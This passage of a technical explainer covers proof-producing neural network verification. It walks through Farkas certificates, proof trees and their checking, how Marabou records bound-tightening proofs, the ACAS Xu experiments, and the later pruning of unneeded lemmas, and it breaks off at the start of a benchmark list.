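The paper's certificate doesn't use $f_2 \ge 0.25$, so it shows that neuron 2 can't be active for these inputs, whatever property is being checked. Because the certificate $(0, 1, 0, 0, 1)$ doesn't use the ranges of $x_1$ and $x_2$, the two-leaf proof shows that the network can't output 0.25 or more for any input, while the query asked only about inputs in those ranges.

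Whether a certificate depends on a split can also be an accident of how the verifier writes the constraints. In the encoding with $a_1 = f_1 - b_1$, row 4 is $f_1 - b_1 - a_1 = 0$, and $a_1 \ge 0$ holds in every branch. The counterpart of the paper's certificate is then $(-2, 1, 0, 2, 0)$, which gives

$$-2x_1 + 2x_2 - b_2 - 2a_1.$$

This is still at most −2, and it no longer needs neuron 1 to be active. The argument only requires $f_1 \ge b_1$, which every ReLU satisfies, but the 2022 encoding obtained it from the equation $f_1 = b_1$. A certificate that doesn't need a phase can help prune other branches. *PICID* (2025) does this by learning conflict clauses, which state that certain phases cannot occur together.

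### The same certificate with rounded numbers

The shorter proof also shows how much rounding a certificate can tolerate. Suppose the solver stores $(0, 0.999, 0, 0, 1.001)$ instead of $(0, 1, 0, 0, 1)$. (These numbers are not from the paper either.) The terms in $b_2$ no longer cancel:

$$0.999(-b_2 - 2f_1) + 1.001(b_2 - f_2) = 0.002\,b_2 - 1.998\,f_1 - 1.001\,f_2.$$

The checker puts in $b_2 = 10$, $f_1 = 0$ and $f_2 = 0.25$, the worst values within the bounds, and gets

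$$0.02 - 0 - 0.25025 = -0.23025.$$

The result is still negative, so the rounded vector is itself a valid certificate. The rounding error reduced the original margin of 0.25 by about 0.02, nearly all of it through the bound $b_2 \le 10$, which the exact certificate didn't use. If that bound were 126, the largest value would be slightly above zero and the checker would have to reject the vector.

An error in the other direction would do almost no harm. The vector $(0, 1.001, 0, 0, 0.999)$ leaves the term $-0.002\,b_2$, which is never positive in this leaf because $b_2 \ge 0$. The largest value of the full combination is −0.24975.

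### Why refuting the leaves proves the whole query

Each certificate refutes only its own leaf. To see why the certificates together rule out any counterexample to the query, suppose one exists. Running the network on that input gives every variable a value, and these values satisfy all the constraints at the root.

We can follow the counterexample down the tree. Consider a split on a neuron with value $b$. If $b \ge 0$, the ReLU makes $f = b$, so the counterexample satisfies the constraints that the active branch adds. If $b \le 0$, the ReLU makes $f = 0$, so it satisfies those that the inactive branch adds. The counterexample therefore passes into at least one branch at every split and eventually reaches a leaf. But the certificate there proves that no values satisfy the leaf's constraints, so the counterexample can't exist.

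This argument works for any order of splits, and different branches may split on different neurons. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) states the same reasoning as proof rules. One rule closes a branch that has a Farkas certificate, and another replaces an open branch with the two branches of a split.

The argument assumes that the root's constraints allow every behavior of the network that is possible within the query. The bound $b_1 \le 0.5$ breaks this assumption. If we changed the weight −2 to 2 and asked whether the output could lie between 2 and 8, every permitted input would be a counterexample, but the certificate $(-1, 0, 0)$ would still "refute" the root.

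A proof must also include both branches of every split. The leaf marked $f_2$ refutes the inactive phase of neuron 2 without using the network's weights, because $f_2 = 0$ contradicts $f_2 \ge 0.25$ in every network of this shape. If a checker accepted that leaf without requiring the active branch, it would accept a proof that no such network can output a number between 0.25 and 0.5.

Each certificate also depends on the bounds of its branch. The vector $(-1, 0, 0)$ works when neuron 1 is inactive because $b_1$ is then at most 0. In the active branch, $b_1$ can be as high as 5, so the same combination can reach $-2 + 1 + 5 = 4$ and does not certify that branch.

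### What the checker does

The checker described by Isac and colleagues goes through the tree as follows:

1. It reads the original query and confirms that the rows, bounds and ReLUs at the root match it.
2. It visits the nodes depth first, finishing one branch before it starts the next, and keeps a list of the rows and bounds that currently hold. When it enters a branch, it adds the constraints of the new phase.
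3. At each split, it confirms that the branches are the phases of a ReLU that occurs in the query.
4. If a node contains bound-tightening lemmas, it confirms that each follows from an allowed rule and a valid vector, then updates the bound.
5. At each leaf, it combines the current rows using the stored vector, works out the largest possible value and confirms that this is negative. If the leaf contains only a variable's name, it confirms that the variable's lower bound is above its upper bound.

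The checker accepts the proof only if every one of these checks succeeds.

For the three-leaf proof, the checker adds $b_1 \le 0$ and $f_1 = 0$, computes −1 at the first leaf, and then must restore the old bounds before entering the active branch. This bookkeeping is easy to get wrong. If the checker failed to restore $b_1 \le 5$, the vector $(-1, 0, 0)$ would also seem to refute the active branch, and a false proof could pass.

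At the last leaf, the checker multiplies five rows by five numbers, adds up seven columns, and selects one bound for each variable with a nonzero coefficient. It never has to choose splits or solve a linear program. Isac and colleagues point out that the checker needs no division, which makes the arithmetic more stable. They propose treating it as trusted code because it is much simpler than a verifier.

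### How large a proof can become

A tree with $L$ leaves has $L - 1$ splits, and recording each split takes only the name of a neuron. The vectors take up nearly all the storage. If every leaf has a vector, the proof contains $L$ numbers for each row.

For an ACAS Xu network, the encoding with $a = f - b$ has 605 rows, 305 for the weighted sums and 300 to define the new variables. Isac and colleagues measured proofs for these networks in 2025 and found an average of about 302,000 vectors per proof, including the vectors that prove lemmas. Each vector has one number per row, so at eight bytes per number an average proof would take almost 1.5 gigabytes, unless the program leaves out the zeros.

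Each vector stays fairly small because it has one entry per row, and the simplex method yields entries whose number of digits grows only polynomially with the size of the query. The main difficulty is the number of leaves, which for some queries must grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

In a simple family of example networks, each network has $n$ separate inputs between −1 and 1, and each input $x$ feeds two identical neurons with outputs $f = \max(x, 0)$ and $f' = \max(x, 0)$. The network's output is the sum of all the differences $f - f'$, which is always zero, so the query "is the output ever −0.25 or less?" is UNSAT. Every branch uses the triangle relaxation for the neurons it has not split, with the triangles based on the input ranges.

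If a branch has not split either neuron of some pair, the relaxation allows $x = 0$, $f = 0$ and $f' = 0.5$ for that pair. All the other inputs and neurons can be zero, whatever phases the branch has fixed, because $b = 0$ belongs to both phases. The output is then −0.5, so the branch's constraints have a solution and no certificate exists. Every leaf must therefore lie below at least $n$ splits, one for each pair, so a tree of two-way splits has at least $2^n$ leaves, which is over a billion for thirty pairs.

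A less rigid proof format would need only $2n$ leaves for the same query. It would prove $f - f' \ge 0$ separately for each pair, using one split and two leaves, and then add the $n$ inequalities. The tree is huge because it has to repeat the argument about each pair for every combination of the other pairs' phases.

More flexible splits may also help. Researchers have studied this question in detail for integer programming, which also relies on branch and bound but requires variables to be whole numbers. *Simple* splits divide the values of one variable, while *general* splits divide the values of a weighted sum of several. *Lower bound on size of branch-and-bound trees for solving lot-sizing problem* (2021) cites problems for which every tree of simple splits has exponential size, but a tree of general splits can have polynomial size.

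But general splits don't always help. Dey, Dubey and Molinaro (2021), in *Lower Bounds on the Size of General Branch-and-Bound Trees*, constructed a packing problem, a covering problem and a travelling salesman problem that require exponential trees even with general splits. Such a bound can be exponential in the number of variables but not in the length of the whole problem when written out. According to *Sub-Exponential Lower Bounds for Branch-and-Bound with General Disjunctions via Interpolation* (2023), every earlier bound of this type came with some caveat. These results concern integer programs, so they don't automatically apply to ReLU networks.

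Suppose a different format gave every UNSAT query a short proof, meaning one whose length grows only polynomially with the query and that a checker can verify in polynomial time. Verification is NP-complete, so one can translate every problem in NP into a verification query of polynomial size. A "no" answer to the original problem becomes an UNSAT query, whose short proof would be short evidence for the "no". Problems whose "no" answers have such evidence form the class coNP. Every problem in NP would therefore also be in coNP, which implies that the two classes are equal.

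Isac and colleagues note that whether NP equals coNP is a major open question. The argument applies to any proof format, including those without splits or Farkas vectors, but it concerns only the worst case. In their 2022 experiments, the 113 UNSAT queries about ACAS Xu networks produced an average of about 13,000 leaves each, far fewer than in the worst case.

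## Marabou in 2022: recording certificates while the solver runs

A verifier that prunes a branch with the simplex algorithm has already done the arithmetic that a Farkas vector describes. In 2022, Isac and colleagues showed how to record that arithmetic as the solver runs. They worked with Marabou, an open-source verifier that has its own simplex solver and splits on the phases of ReLU neurons. Most of their method deals with bound tightening, which neural network verifiers do constantly. The earlier proof-producing simplex solvers they cite did not support it.

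### What the simplex solver already knows

The simplex algorithm keeps its equations in a table called the tableau. Each row has the form $x_i = \sum_j c_j x_j$, which expresses the row's basic variable $x_i$ in terms of non-basic variables $x_j$. The algorithm also keeps a trial value for every variable, and these values always satisfy the equations but may violate some bounds. To repair a violation, the algorithm changes a non-basic variable's value or performs a pivot, in which a basic and a non-basic variable swap roles. A pivot solves one row for a different variable and substitutes the result into the other rows. These steps only multiply rows by numbers and add them, so every row that ever appears in the tableau is a weighted sum of the original rows.

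The solver can read those weights directly from the tableau. Add an extra variable $s_k$ to each original row $k$ and fix it at zero, so that it changes nothing. Now take the leaf of the two-neuron network in which both neurons are active. At some point the solver reaches the row $b_2 = -2x_1 + 2x_2$, which looks like this with the extra variables included:

$$-2x_1 + 2x_2 - b_2 - 2s_1 + s_2 - 2s_4 = 0.$$

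The coefficients of $s_1$ to $s_5$ are $(-2, 1, 0, -2, 0)$, which is the certificate for that leaf. This always works because each pivot applies the same operations to the extra columns as to the rest of the table.

Simplex can return UNSAT when a variable's lower bound is above its upper bound, or when a basic variable violates a bound and no other variable in its row can move in the direction that would reduce the violation. The second case occurs in the example when the trial values are $x_1 = 2$, $x_2 = 1$ and $b_2 = -2$. The active phase requires $b_2 \ge 0$, so $b_2$ has to rise. For that, $x_1$ would have to fall or $x_2$ would have to rise, but $x_1$ is at its lower bound and $x_2$ is at its upper bound.

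The second situation reduces to the first. If no change to the other variables in the row can raise $b_2$ above −2, the row proves the upper bound $b_2 \le -2$, which is below the lower bound of 0. So whenever simplex returns UNSAT, some variable has a lower bound that exceeds its upper bound, and the proof only has to show how those two bounds were derived.

### One vector for each bound

Explaining a bound would be easy if the solver derived it in one step from the bounds in the query. In practice, the solver tightens bounds repeatedly and uses each new bound to derive others. Write $l'$ and $u'$ for the current bounds. From a row $x_i = \sum_j c_j x_j$, the solver can derive

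$$u'(x_i) = \sum_{c_j > 0} c_j\, u'(x_j) \; + \sum_{c_j < 0} c_j\, l'(x_j),$$

and it keeps the result if it is lower than the old upper bound. Lower bounds work the same way with the roles of $l'$ and $u'$ exchanged.

Isac and colleagues store just two vectors per variable, one for its current lower bound and one for its current upper bound. This avoids storing a separate proof for every new bound, which would be wasteful because one run can tighten bounds many thousands of times and many of the new bounds play no part in the final contradiction. They distinguish ground bounds, which come from the query or from a split, from dynamic bounds, which the solver derives as it runs. Each vector shows how to obtain the current bound from the equations and the ground bounds alone, however many steps the solver took to find it.

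Let $U(x_i)$ be the vector for the upper bound of $x_i$ and $L(x_i)$ the vector for its lower bound. All of them start at zero. When the solver tightens an upper bound using a row $e$, it also computes

$$U(x_i) = \sum_{c_j > 0} c_j\, U(x_j) \; + \sum_{c_j < 0} c_j\, L(x_j) \; + \; \mathrm{coef}(e),$$

where $\mathrm{coef}(e)$ contains the weights that produce $e$ from the original rows, with $e$ written as $\sum_j c_j x_j - x_i = 0$. This formula repeats the previous one with vectors in place of bounds, plus one term for the row itself.

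In the leaf where both neurons are active, three tightenings are enough:

| Row used | New bound | Its vector |
|---|---|---|
| row 1: $b_1 = x_1 - x_2$ | $b_1 \ge 2 - 1 = 1$ | $L(b_1) = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0)$ |
| row 4: $f_1 = b_1$ | $f_1 \ge 1$ | $L(f_1) = (1, 0, 0, 1, 0)$ |
| row 2: $b_2 = -2f_1$ | $b_2 \le -2$ | $U(b_2) = (-2, 1, 0, -2, 0)$ |

The third vector is $-2$ times the second, plus $(0, 1, 0, 0, 0)$ for row 2. Combining the original rows with its entries as coefficients gives $-2x_1 + 2x_2 - b_2 = 0$, or $b_2 = -2x_1 + 2x_2$. The largest value of the right side within the ground bounds is $-2$, which is the upper bound on $b_2$. The intermediate bounds on $b_1$ and $f_1$ are no longer needed.

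Sometimes the variable itself remains on the right-hand side. Suppose $z = x/2$, $x = z + 1$ and $x \le 4$. The first equation gives $z \le 2$, and the second then gives $x \le 3$. Adding the two equations produces $x = x/2 + 1$, and putting the ground bound $x \le 4$ into the right-hand side gives 3 again. (The two equations actually force $x = 2$, but the vector only has to justify the bound that the solver derived.)

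The general proof is by induction. A zero vector reproduces a ground bound. If the vectors for all the earlier bounds are correct, adding them in the same proportions as the bounds were added gives a correct vector for the new bound.

When the lower bound of some $x_i$ exceeds its upper bound, the solver subtracts one vector from the other:

$$w = U(x_i) - L(x_i).$$

To see why $w$ is a Farkas vector, let $r$ be the combination of rows that $U(x_i)$ produces and $s$ the one that $L(x_i)$ produces. For all values within the ground bounds, $r + x_i \le u'(x_i)$ and $s + x_i \ge l'(x_i)$. Subtracting the second inequality from the first gives

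$$r - s \le u'(x_i) - l'(x_i) < 0.$$

The combination $r - s$ is therefore negative everywhere within the bounds, as the bounded form of the lemma requires.

In the example, the bound $b_2 \ge 0$ comes from the split, so $L(b_2)$ is zero and $w$ equals $U(b_2)$. In the leaf where neuron 1 is inactive, the bound $b_1 \le 0$ comes from the split, so $U(b_1)$ is zero. Row 1 gives $b_1 \ge 1$ with $L(b_1) = (1, 0, 0)$, so $U(b_1) - L(b_1)$ is $(-1, 0, 0)$, the other certificate in the paper's proof tree.

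With $n$ variables and $m$ rows, the method stores $2nm$ numbers, so its memory use is $O(n \cdot m)$ however many bounds the solver tightens. An ACAS Xu network in the encoding with $a = f - b$ has about 910 variables and 605 rows, which makes 1.1 million numbers, or less than nine megabytes at eight bytes each. This covers only the vectors in current use, and the finished proof also needs a vector for every leaf.

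### What happens at a split

A split changes the ground bounds. In the inactive phase, for example, $b \le 0$ and $f \le 0$ become ground bounds, and the solver resets their vectors to zero. It keeps all the other vectors, including those it computed from the old ground bounds.

Keeping these vectors after a split is safe because splits only tighten bounds. Isac and colleagues give the example of a vector that proves $y \le u(x) - l(z)$. If $u(x) = 4$ and $l(z) = 1$, it proves $y \le 3$. If a split then lowers $u(x)$ to 2, the same vector proves $y \le 1$. The solver may still have the bound recorded as 3, in which case the vector proves a tighter bound than necessary.

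When the solver leaves a branch, it has to restore the earlier vectors along with the bounds, because a vector from inside the branch may not prove its bound outside that branch.

### Bounds that come from a ReLU

The vectors can explain any bound that follows from adding up linear constraints. Verifiers also derive bounds from the ReLUs themselves. For a neuron with input $b$ and output $f$, the 2022 version of Marabou could record five such steps:

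- If $f \ge l$ and $l$ is positive, then $b \ge l$.
- If $b \ge l$ and $l$ is positive, then $f \ge l$.
- If $f \le u$, then $b \le u$.
- If $b \le u$ and $u$ is zero or negative, then $f \le 0$.
- If $b \le u$ and $u$ is positive, then $f \le u$.

The second and third rules follow from $f \ge b$, so an ordinary vector can justify them if the constraints include that inequality. The other three generally depend on the bend in the ReLU. For instance, suppose the fourth rule is applied to the second neuron of the example, with $b_2$ between −10 and 10. The constraints $f_2 \ge 0$ and $f_2 \ge b_2$ put no upper limit on $f_2$. The triangle relaxation adds $f_2 \le (b_2 + 10)/2$, which still allows $f_2 = 5$ when $b_2 = 0$. That point satisfies every linear constraint on the neuron, so no multipliers for those constraints can prove $f_2 \le 0$.

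Marabou records these steps as bound-tightening lemmas. Each lemma contains the new bound, the name of the rule, and a vector for each existing bound that the rule relies on. The checker uses each vector to confirm the corresponding existing bound and then applies the rule itself, so its developers must fix the list of permitted rules in advance. The vectors are in effect Farkas certificates because, as *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) explains, proving $x \le a$ is equivalent to refuting $x > a$.

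The new bound then becomes a ground bound with a zero vector, and it holds at that node of the proof tree and everywhere below it. The solver can now use the bound in ordinary vectors, like any bound from the query.

With one lemma, the solver can refute the two-neuron query without any split. Row 2 is $b_2 = -2f_1$, and $f_1$ is never negative, so $b_2 \le 0$. The vector $(0, 1, 0)$ certifies this bound. The fourth rule then gives $f_2 \le 0$, which contradicts the query's requirement that $f_2 \ge 0.25$. The proof is a single node containing the lemma and the name $f_2$, instead of a tree with two splits and three leaves. Isac and colleagues use the same lemma in a slightly larger example in 2025.

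The proof ends with a variable's name because subtracting the vectors for the two bounds on $f_2$ would not yield a contradiction. Both bounds are now ground bounds, so their vectors are zero, and so is the difference. A zero vector combines the rows into $0 = 0$.

Lemmas reduce the number of splits, but each one adds at least one vector to the proof. These vectors probably make up most of a typical proof. The 2025 proofs for ACAS Xu averaged about 302,000 vectors, compared with about 13,000 leaves per UNSAT query in 2022. The two sets of runs used different versions of Marabou and did not solve exactly the same queries, but so large a gap is hard to explain without many lemmas. The solver records each lemma as soon as it derives it, before it is clear whether the final proof will need it, and a later method removes the unneeded ones.

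### The test on ACAS Xu

Isac and colleagues tested the method on 45 ACAS Xu networks, checking four properties on each. Marabou returned UNSAT on 113 of the 180 queries, and the proofs for those 113 had more than 1.46 million leaves.

The checker rejected the vectors at 77 leaves, or about one in 19,000. These leaves came from 16 of the 113 queries, and the other 97 proofs passed in full. Most of the 16 had very few rejected leaves, but one had a large share of the 77. The paper suggests that this query is numerically difficult in itself, perhaps because some of its equations have very small coefficients. The 2025 runs support this to some extent, since one query again either failed the check or ran out of memory.

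The checker may reject a leaf because rounding has spoiled the vector for an empty branch, or because the verifier has pruned a branch that contains a counterexample. It can't distinguish these cases, so the paper passes each rejected leaf to cvc5, an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver. SMT solvers decide whether logical formulas that include arithmetic have a solution, and they typically use exact numbers. The solver found all 77 branches empty, taking less than 20 seconds for each and less than 26 minutes of computing in total.

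SMT solvers perform very badly on whole neural networks, but they can solve the leaves quickly. By the time the search reaches a leaf, Marabou has fixed many phases and tightened many bounds, so the remaining problem is much easier than the original query. A fast verifier can therefore do the search, and an exact solver can handle the few leaves where precision matters.

For the 16 affected queries, however, one has to trust cvc5's answer at the failed leaves, because the checker did not confirm a vector there. Isac and colleagues point out that a proof-producing SMT solver could supply the missing proofs, which one could then insert into the tree. *PICID*, a later tool that builds on Marabou, tests each vector before writing it and marks a failed leaf as a "hole", meaning an unproven step.

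The check found no wrong UNSAT answers in this experiment, because every branch with a rejected vector turned out to be empty. The results are good evidence that a verifier can produce certificates reliably, but they don't show how often certificates would catch a real mistake.

Recording the proofs increased running time by 5.7% on average. The paper reports that checking took less time than solving, "by a factor of 66.5% on average". This most likely means that checking took about a third of the solving time, but it could also mean two thirds.

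Checking a proof isn't always faster than verifying the query, though. In 2025, Isac and colleagues ran the same kind of proof production on image classifiers with seven layers of 250 neurons each. On the 104 UNSAT queries they compared, Marabou took an average of 1,278 seconds to verify a query and 1,633 seconds to check its proof, before they removed unnecessary lemmas.

### What the 2022 figures leave out

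Marabou simplifies every query before the search begins, and the 2022 proofs start only after this preprocessing. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes the preprocessor, which tightens bounds across the whole query, replaces a ReLU with linear constraints if its phase is already certain, merges variables that are always equal, and removes variables that are constant. The proof shows only that the simplified query is UNSAT, so if the simplification was wrong, the original query may still have a counterexample.

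If a preprocessing bug produced the false bound $b_1 \le 0.5$ from the two-neuron example, the checker would accept the refutation of the root that follows from it. *PICID* still leaves preprocessing outside its proofs, and notes that proofs of preprocessing have been a challenge for SMT solvers as well.

Isac and colleagues had not yet adapted all of Marabou's methods for tightening bounds, so they switched off the unsupported ones for the experiments. The 5.7% figure therefore measures the extra time spent keeping records, but not the time Marabou loses by working without those methods.

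That loss could be considerable. Outside proof mode, Marabou 2.0 by default runs the DeepPoly or CROWN analysis, which bounds each neuron by linear functions of earlier neurons. According to Wu and colleagues, it runs every time the search reaches a new state, and the solver immediately uses the bounds it finds. A proof that relies on such a bound would also have to justify the linear relaxation behind it, and the 2022 lemmas can't justify that step. In 2025, Isac and colleagues still listed support for this type of analysis as future work.

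Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, confirm that verifiers still run slower when producing proofs because they switch off some optimisations. They propose a way to produce proofs while using one family of these optimisations, which replace the network with a smaller one whose possible outputs include all of the original's. The proof would have two parts, one showing that the smaller network is safe and the other that it covers the original. The paper reports no implementation or evaluation, so the proposal does not yet change what Marabou can prove.

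Users of the 2022 version also had to trust the checker's code, which had not been formally verified. Two years later, Wu and colleagues wrote that a "formally verified and precise" checker was still under development.

Memory was the most obvious obstacle when Isac and colleagues repeated the ACAS Xu experiment in 2025 with a limit of 16 gigabytes per query. Without reducing the proofs, Marabou solved 123 of the 180 queries (82 UNSAT and 41 SAT) and ran out of memory on the other 57. No query reached the five-hour time limit.

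## Removing unneeded steps from a proof

Every leaf of a proof tree must be kept, because each one refutes a different part of the query, but many of the lemmas can be removed. In 2025, Isac and colleagues extended Marabou so that whenever it refutes a leaf, it identifies which bound-tightening lemmas the refutation needs and deletes the others. It does this during the search, so unneeded lemmas don't accumulate in memory.

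### Splits that change only bounds

The method depends on how Marabou encodes a split. The 2022 version added the row $f = b$ for each active neuron, so a refutation could depend on a split through either a bound or an extra row. The newer encoding gives every ReLU a variable $a = f - b$ before the search starts, so fixing either phase only changes bounds. In the active phase, $a \le 0$ and $a \ge 0$ force $f = b$, as the extra row did.

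The same trick works for other functions made of linear pieces. Wu and colleagues give the example $y = \max(x_1, x_2)$, which gets two new variables, $a_1 = y - x_1$ and $a_2 = y - x_2$, both at least zero. One branch adds $a_1 \le 0$ and the other adds $a_2 \le 0$.

The change was originally meant to make the solver faster. Adding an equation forces the simplex solver to rebuild its tableau, and the solver also had to save the whole tableau at each split to restore it later. With the new encoding, it saves only the bounds. Wu and colleagues found that this cut the simplex engine's running time by more than 50% and greatly reduced memory use. However, the encoding adds one variable and one row for each neuron.

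Everything that distinguishes one branch of a proof from another, whether it came from a split or a lemma, is in the list of bounds. So checking which bounds a refutation uses is enough to determine what it depends on.

### Working back from a leaf

Suppose the vector $w$ refutes a leaf, and combining the rows with $w$ gives $\sum_i c_i x_i$. The refutation uses the upper bound of $x_i$ if $c_i$ is positive and the lower bound if $c_i$ is negative.

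Marabou stores the origin of every bound, which can be the query, a split or a lemma. The lemmas behind the bounds that $w$ uses are the leaf's direct dependencies. Each of these lemmas has its own proof vector, which may use bounds from earlier lemmas, so the analysis repeats the procedure on those vectors. It marks each lemma it reaches and analyses it only once. When it finishes, the marked lemmas are sufficient to refute the leaf.

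The analysis could loop forever if it always looked up the current bound on a variable. Suppose lemma 7 uses $p \le 5$ to derive a bound on another variable $q$, and lemma 9 later uses that bound to derive $p \le 4$. The current bound on $p$ now comes from lemma 9, so tracing lemma 7 would lead to lemma 9 and back to lemma 7. To avoid this, Marabou numbers the lemmas in the order it derives them. When it analyses lemma 7, it considers only bounds that existed before lemma 7, so it finds $p \le 5$. Each step back leads to a lemma with a lower number, so the analysis must stop.

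The paper illustrates the method with a network that has two inputs and three ReLU neurons:

$$b_1 = x_1 - x_2, \quad b_2 = -2f_1, \quad b_3 = f_1, \quad y = f_2 + 2f_3.$$

Both inputs lie between 1 and 2, and the query asks whether $y$ can be −1 or less. It can't, because $y$ is a sum of nonnegative terms. The rows that matter here are

$$\begin{aligned} \text{row 2:} \quad & 2f_1 + b_2 = 0, \\ \text{row 3:} \quad & f_1 - b_3 = 0, \\ \text{row 4:} \quad & f_2 + 2f_3 - y = 0. \end{aligned}$$

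Row 1 defines $b_1$, and rows 5 to 7 define the variables $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$. For simplicity, the paper assumes that every bound the query doesn't give is −1 or 1. (That is too tight for $b_2$, which reaches −2 when $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$, but none of the vectors below uses its lower bound.)

The solver learns two lemmas at the root:

- Row 2 gives $b_2 \le 0$, so neuron 2 is inactive and $f_2 \le 0$.
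- Row 4 gives $f_3 \le -0.5$, from which the solver derives $b_3 \le 0$.

It then refutes the query with the vector $(0, 0, -1, -2, 0, 0, 0)$, which yields

$$-f_1 + b_3 - 2f_2 - 4f_3 + 2y.$$

The coefficient of $b_3$ is positive, so the refutation uses $b_3 \le 0$ and depends on the second lemma. The coefficient of $f_2$ is negative, so the refutation uses the lower bound $f_2 \ge 0$, which every ReLU satisfies, and not the upper bound $f_2 \le 0$. The vector that proves the second lemma doesn't use that upper bound either, so the first lemma is unnecessary. In the two-neuron query from 2022, the corresponding lemma was nearly the whole proof.

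Programs that check proofs from SAT solvers already removed unneeded steps. A SAT solver decides whether a formula with only true-or-false variables can be true. One checker, *DRAT-trim*, works backwards through a proof, marks the clauses the proof needs, and can output a shorter proof. Isac and colleagues do their analysis earlier, each time the solver refutes a leaf, because a verifier that waits until the end may run out of memory before it has a complete proof.

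Marabou can't delete every unmarked lemma straight away, because another leaf below the node where it learned the lemma might still use it. Once Marabou has finished the whole subtree below that node, no later leaf can use the lemma, so Marabou deletes it if it is still unmarked. It can therefore delete unmarked lemmas learned deep in the tree early, but has to keep any learned at the root until the end of the search.

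### Using up the slack

Dependency analysis keeps every lemma that a refutation uses, but a refutation may use a lemma without needing it. In the example, the combined expression can be at most

$$-0 + 0 - 2 \cdot 0 - 4 \cdot 0 + 2 \cdot (-1) = -2.$$

Any negative largest value refutes the query, so we can loosen some of the bounds. Without the second lemma, the upper bound on $b_3$ goes back to 1 and the largest value rises to −1, which is still negative. We can therefore remove the second lemma too, which leaves a single vector as the proof.

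In general, call the largest value of the combined expression $\Delta$. The distance from $\Delta$ to zero is the slack of the refutation. A lemma's contribution is the amount by which it lowers $\Delta$, compared with the bound in the original query. If the lemma lowered an upper bound from $u_i^{\text{in}}$ to $u_i$, removing it raises the largest value by at most

$$c_i\,(u_i^{\text{in}} - u_i).$$

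For a lemma that raised a lower bound from $l_i^{\text{in}}$ to $l_i$, the amount is $|c_i|\,(l_i - l_i^{\text{in}})$. The paper defines contributions as negative numbers, so the lemma in the example has a contribution of −1. The paper's formula for lower bounds has the wrong sign, but this doesn't affect the result if the program compares absolute values. The estimate is conservative because, without the lemma, a split or another lemma may still keep the bound tighter than it was in the query.

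The greedy version of the method sorts the lemmas that a vector uses by the size of their contributions. It removes them from smallest to largest and stops when the next removal would push the total removed contribution above the slack. This removes as many lemmas as possible, because if any $k$ of them fit within the slack together, the $k$ with the smallest contributions also do.

Marabou minimises a vector's dependencies before it looks further back in the proof, so it doesn't analyse lemmas that only a removed lemma needed. It treats vectors that prove lemmas the same way as those that refute leaves. A lemma's slack is the gap between the bound its vector must prove and the bound it achieves. This gap can arise because splits tighten the bounds after the solver has computed the vector, which may then prove more than the lemma requires.

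The published algorithm removes a lemma as long as the running total $\delta$ satisfies $\delta \le |\Delta|$. That is right for a vector that proves a lemma, since reaching the required bound exactly is enough. But it is wrong at a leaf. If the query in the example allowed $b_3$ to be as high as 2, the lemma's contribution would be 2, exactly equal to the slack. The test would remove the lemma, and the largest value would become

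$$-0 + 2 - 2 \cdot 0 - 4 \cdot 0 + 2 \cdot (-1) = 0.$$

If the largest value of the combined expression is zero, there is no contradiction, because the expression has to equal zero. So the test at leaves should be the strict inequality $\delta < |\Delta|$.

If the checker is correct, neither this mistake nor any other bug in the minimisation can make a false proof pass. The checker recomputes each leaf's largest value from the bounds that remain in the proof, and rejects the leaf if that value isn't negative.

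Exact ties are probably rare in networks whose weights have many digits. Near ties matter more in practice, because the slack also protects a certificate against rounding errors. In the example, removing the lemma halves the distance from zero, and in other cases the greedy method may leave almost no slack. A safer version would stop a little earlier. But the published results don't suggest this caused many failures. Isac and colleagues mention a failed check for only one ACAS Xu query.

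### Savings across the whole tree

The greedy method minimises the number of lemmas that one vector uses directly, which may not be best for the whole proof. Suppose a refutation has a slack of 1 and uses three lemmas. The first contributes 0.9 and depends on fifty earlier lemmas, while the other two contribute 0.3 and 0.4 and depend on none. The greedy method removes the two small ones and keeps the first, along with the fifty lemmas it needs. Removing the first lemma and keeping the other two would have been much better.

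A second version, which the paper calls global, therefore counts how many lemmas each dependency rests on, directly or indirectly. It tries to remove the dependencies with the highest counts first and uses the contributions only to break ties. If removing a lemma would take more than the remaining slack, it keeps that lemma and tries the next. At the end, the remaining slack is too small to remove any other single lemma, but a different order might have removed more, because one lemma with a high count and a large contribution can use up slack that would have been enough to remove many others.

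The global algorithm repeats its pass through the list until nothing changes, but one pass is enough. The running total never falls, so a lemma that didn't fit the first time won't fit later.

When choosing which lemmas to remove from a vector's list, both versions also skip those that other parts of the proof already use. In one of the paper's examples, a vector has a slack of 1 and depends on two lemmas with contributions of 0.5 and 0.6. Other parts of the proof already use the first lemma, so removing it from this vector's list would use up half the slack without shortening the proof, and would leave too little slack to remove the second. Marabou therefore skips the first lemma and removes the second. The outcome can depend on the order in which the solver reaches the leaves, because once an early leaf keeps a lemma, later leaves can use it without making the proof longer.

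### Minimal for one vector

Both versions leave the vector unchanged and identify which lemmas its combination of rows doesn't need. A different combination might need fewer lemmas.

The example has a simpler refutation that uses only the output equation. The vector $(0, 0, 0, -1, 0, 0, 0)$ multiplies row 4 by −1 and gives

$$-f_2 - 2f_3 + y \;\le\; -0 - 2 \cdot 0 - 1 = -1.$$

This uses only $f_2 \ge 0$, $f_3 \ge 0$ and $y \le -1$, all of which were there from the start. It amounts to the argument a person would give, that a sum of nonnegative terms can't be negative. The paper's vector combines this with row 3, which adds $-f_1 + b_3$ to the expression. The worst-case value of that part is never below zero, so it doesn't help the refutation. The lemma about $b_3$ seemed relevant only because of that part.

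With the bounds in the paper, the greedy method still removes both lemmas. But if the query allowed $b_3$ to be up to 3, the second lemma would contribute 3 and the slack would be only 2. The method would then keep the lemma and return the result as minimal, although the output equation alone would still refute the query.

The solver had this shorter refutation before it recorded the lemma. To derive $b_3 \le 0$, it first proved $f_3 \le -0.5$ with the vector $(0, 0, 0, -0.5, 0, 0, 0)$, which is half of the certificate above. Since $f_3$ can't be negative, the solver could have returned UNSAT at that point.

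Isac and colleagues list changing the vector as future work. Finding the vector that needs the fewest lemmas is likely hard, for the same reason that finding the smallest irreducible infeasible subsystem is. Dropping the lemmas one at a time, as Chinneck and Dravnieks do with constraints, would take less computation, but each attempt means solving another linear program. The existing method only adds up numbers that the solver already has. Isac and colleagues also suggest removing dense vectors first, meaning those with few zeros, because a dense vector tends to use many bounds and therefore many lemmas.

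### Results on six benchmarks

Isac and colleagues tested the method on six sets of queries, each time on a single processor core:

- ACAS Xu, with the same 45 networks and four properties per network as in 2022.
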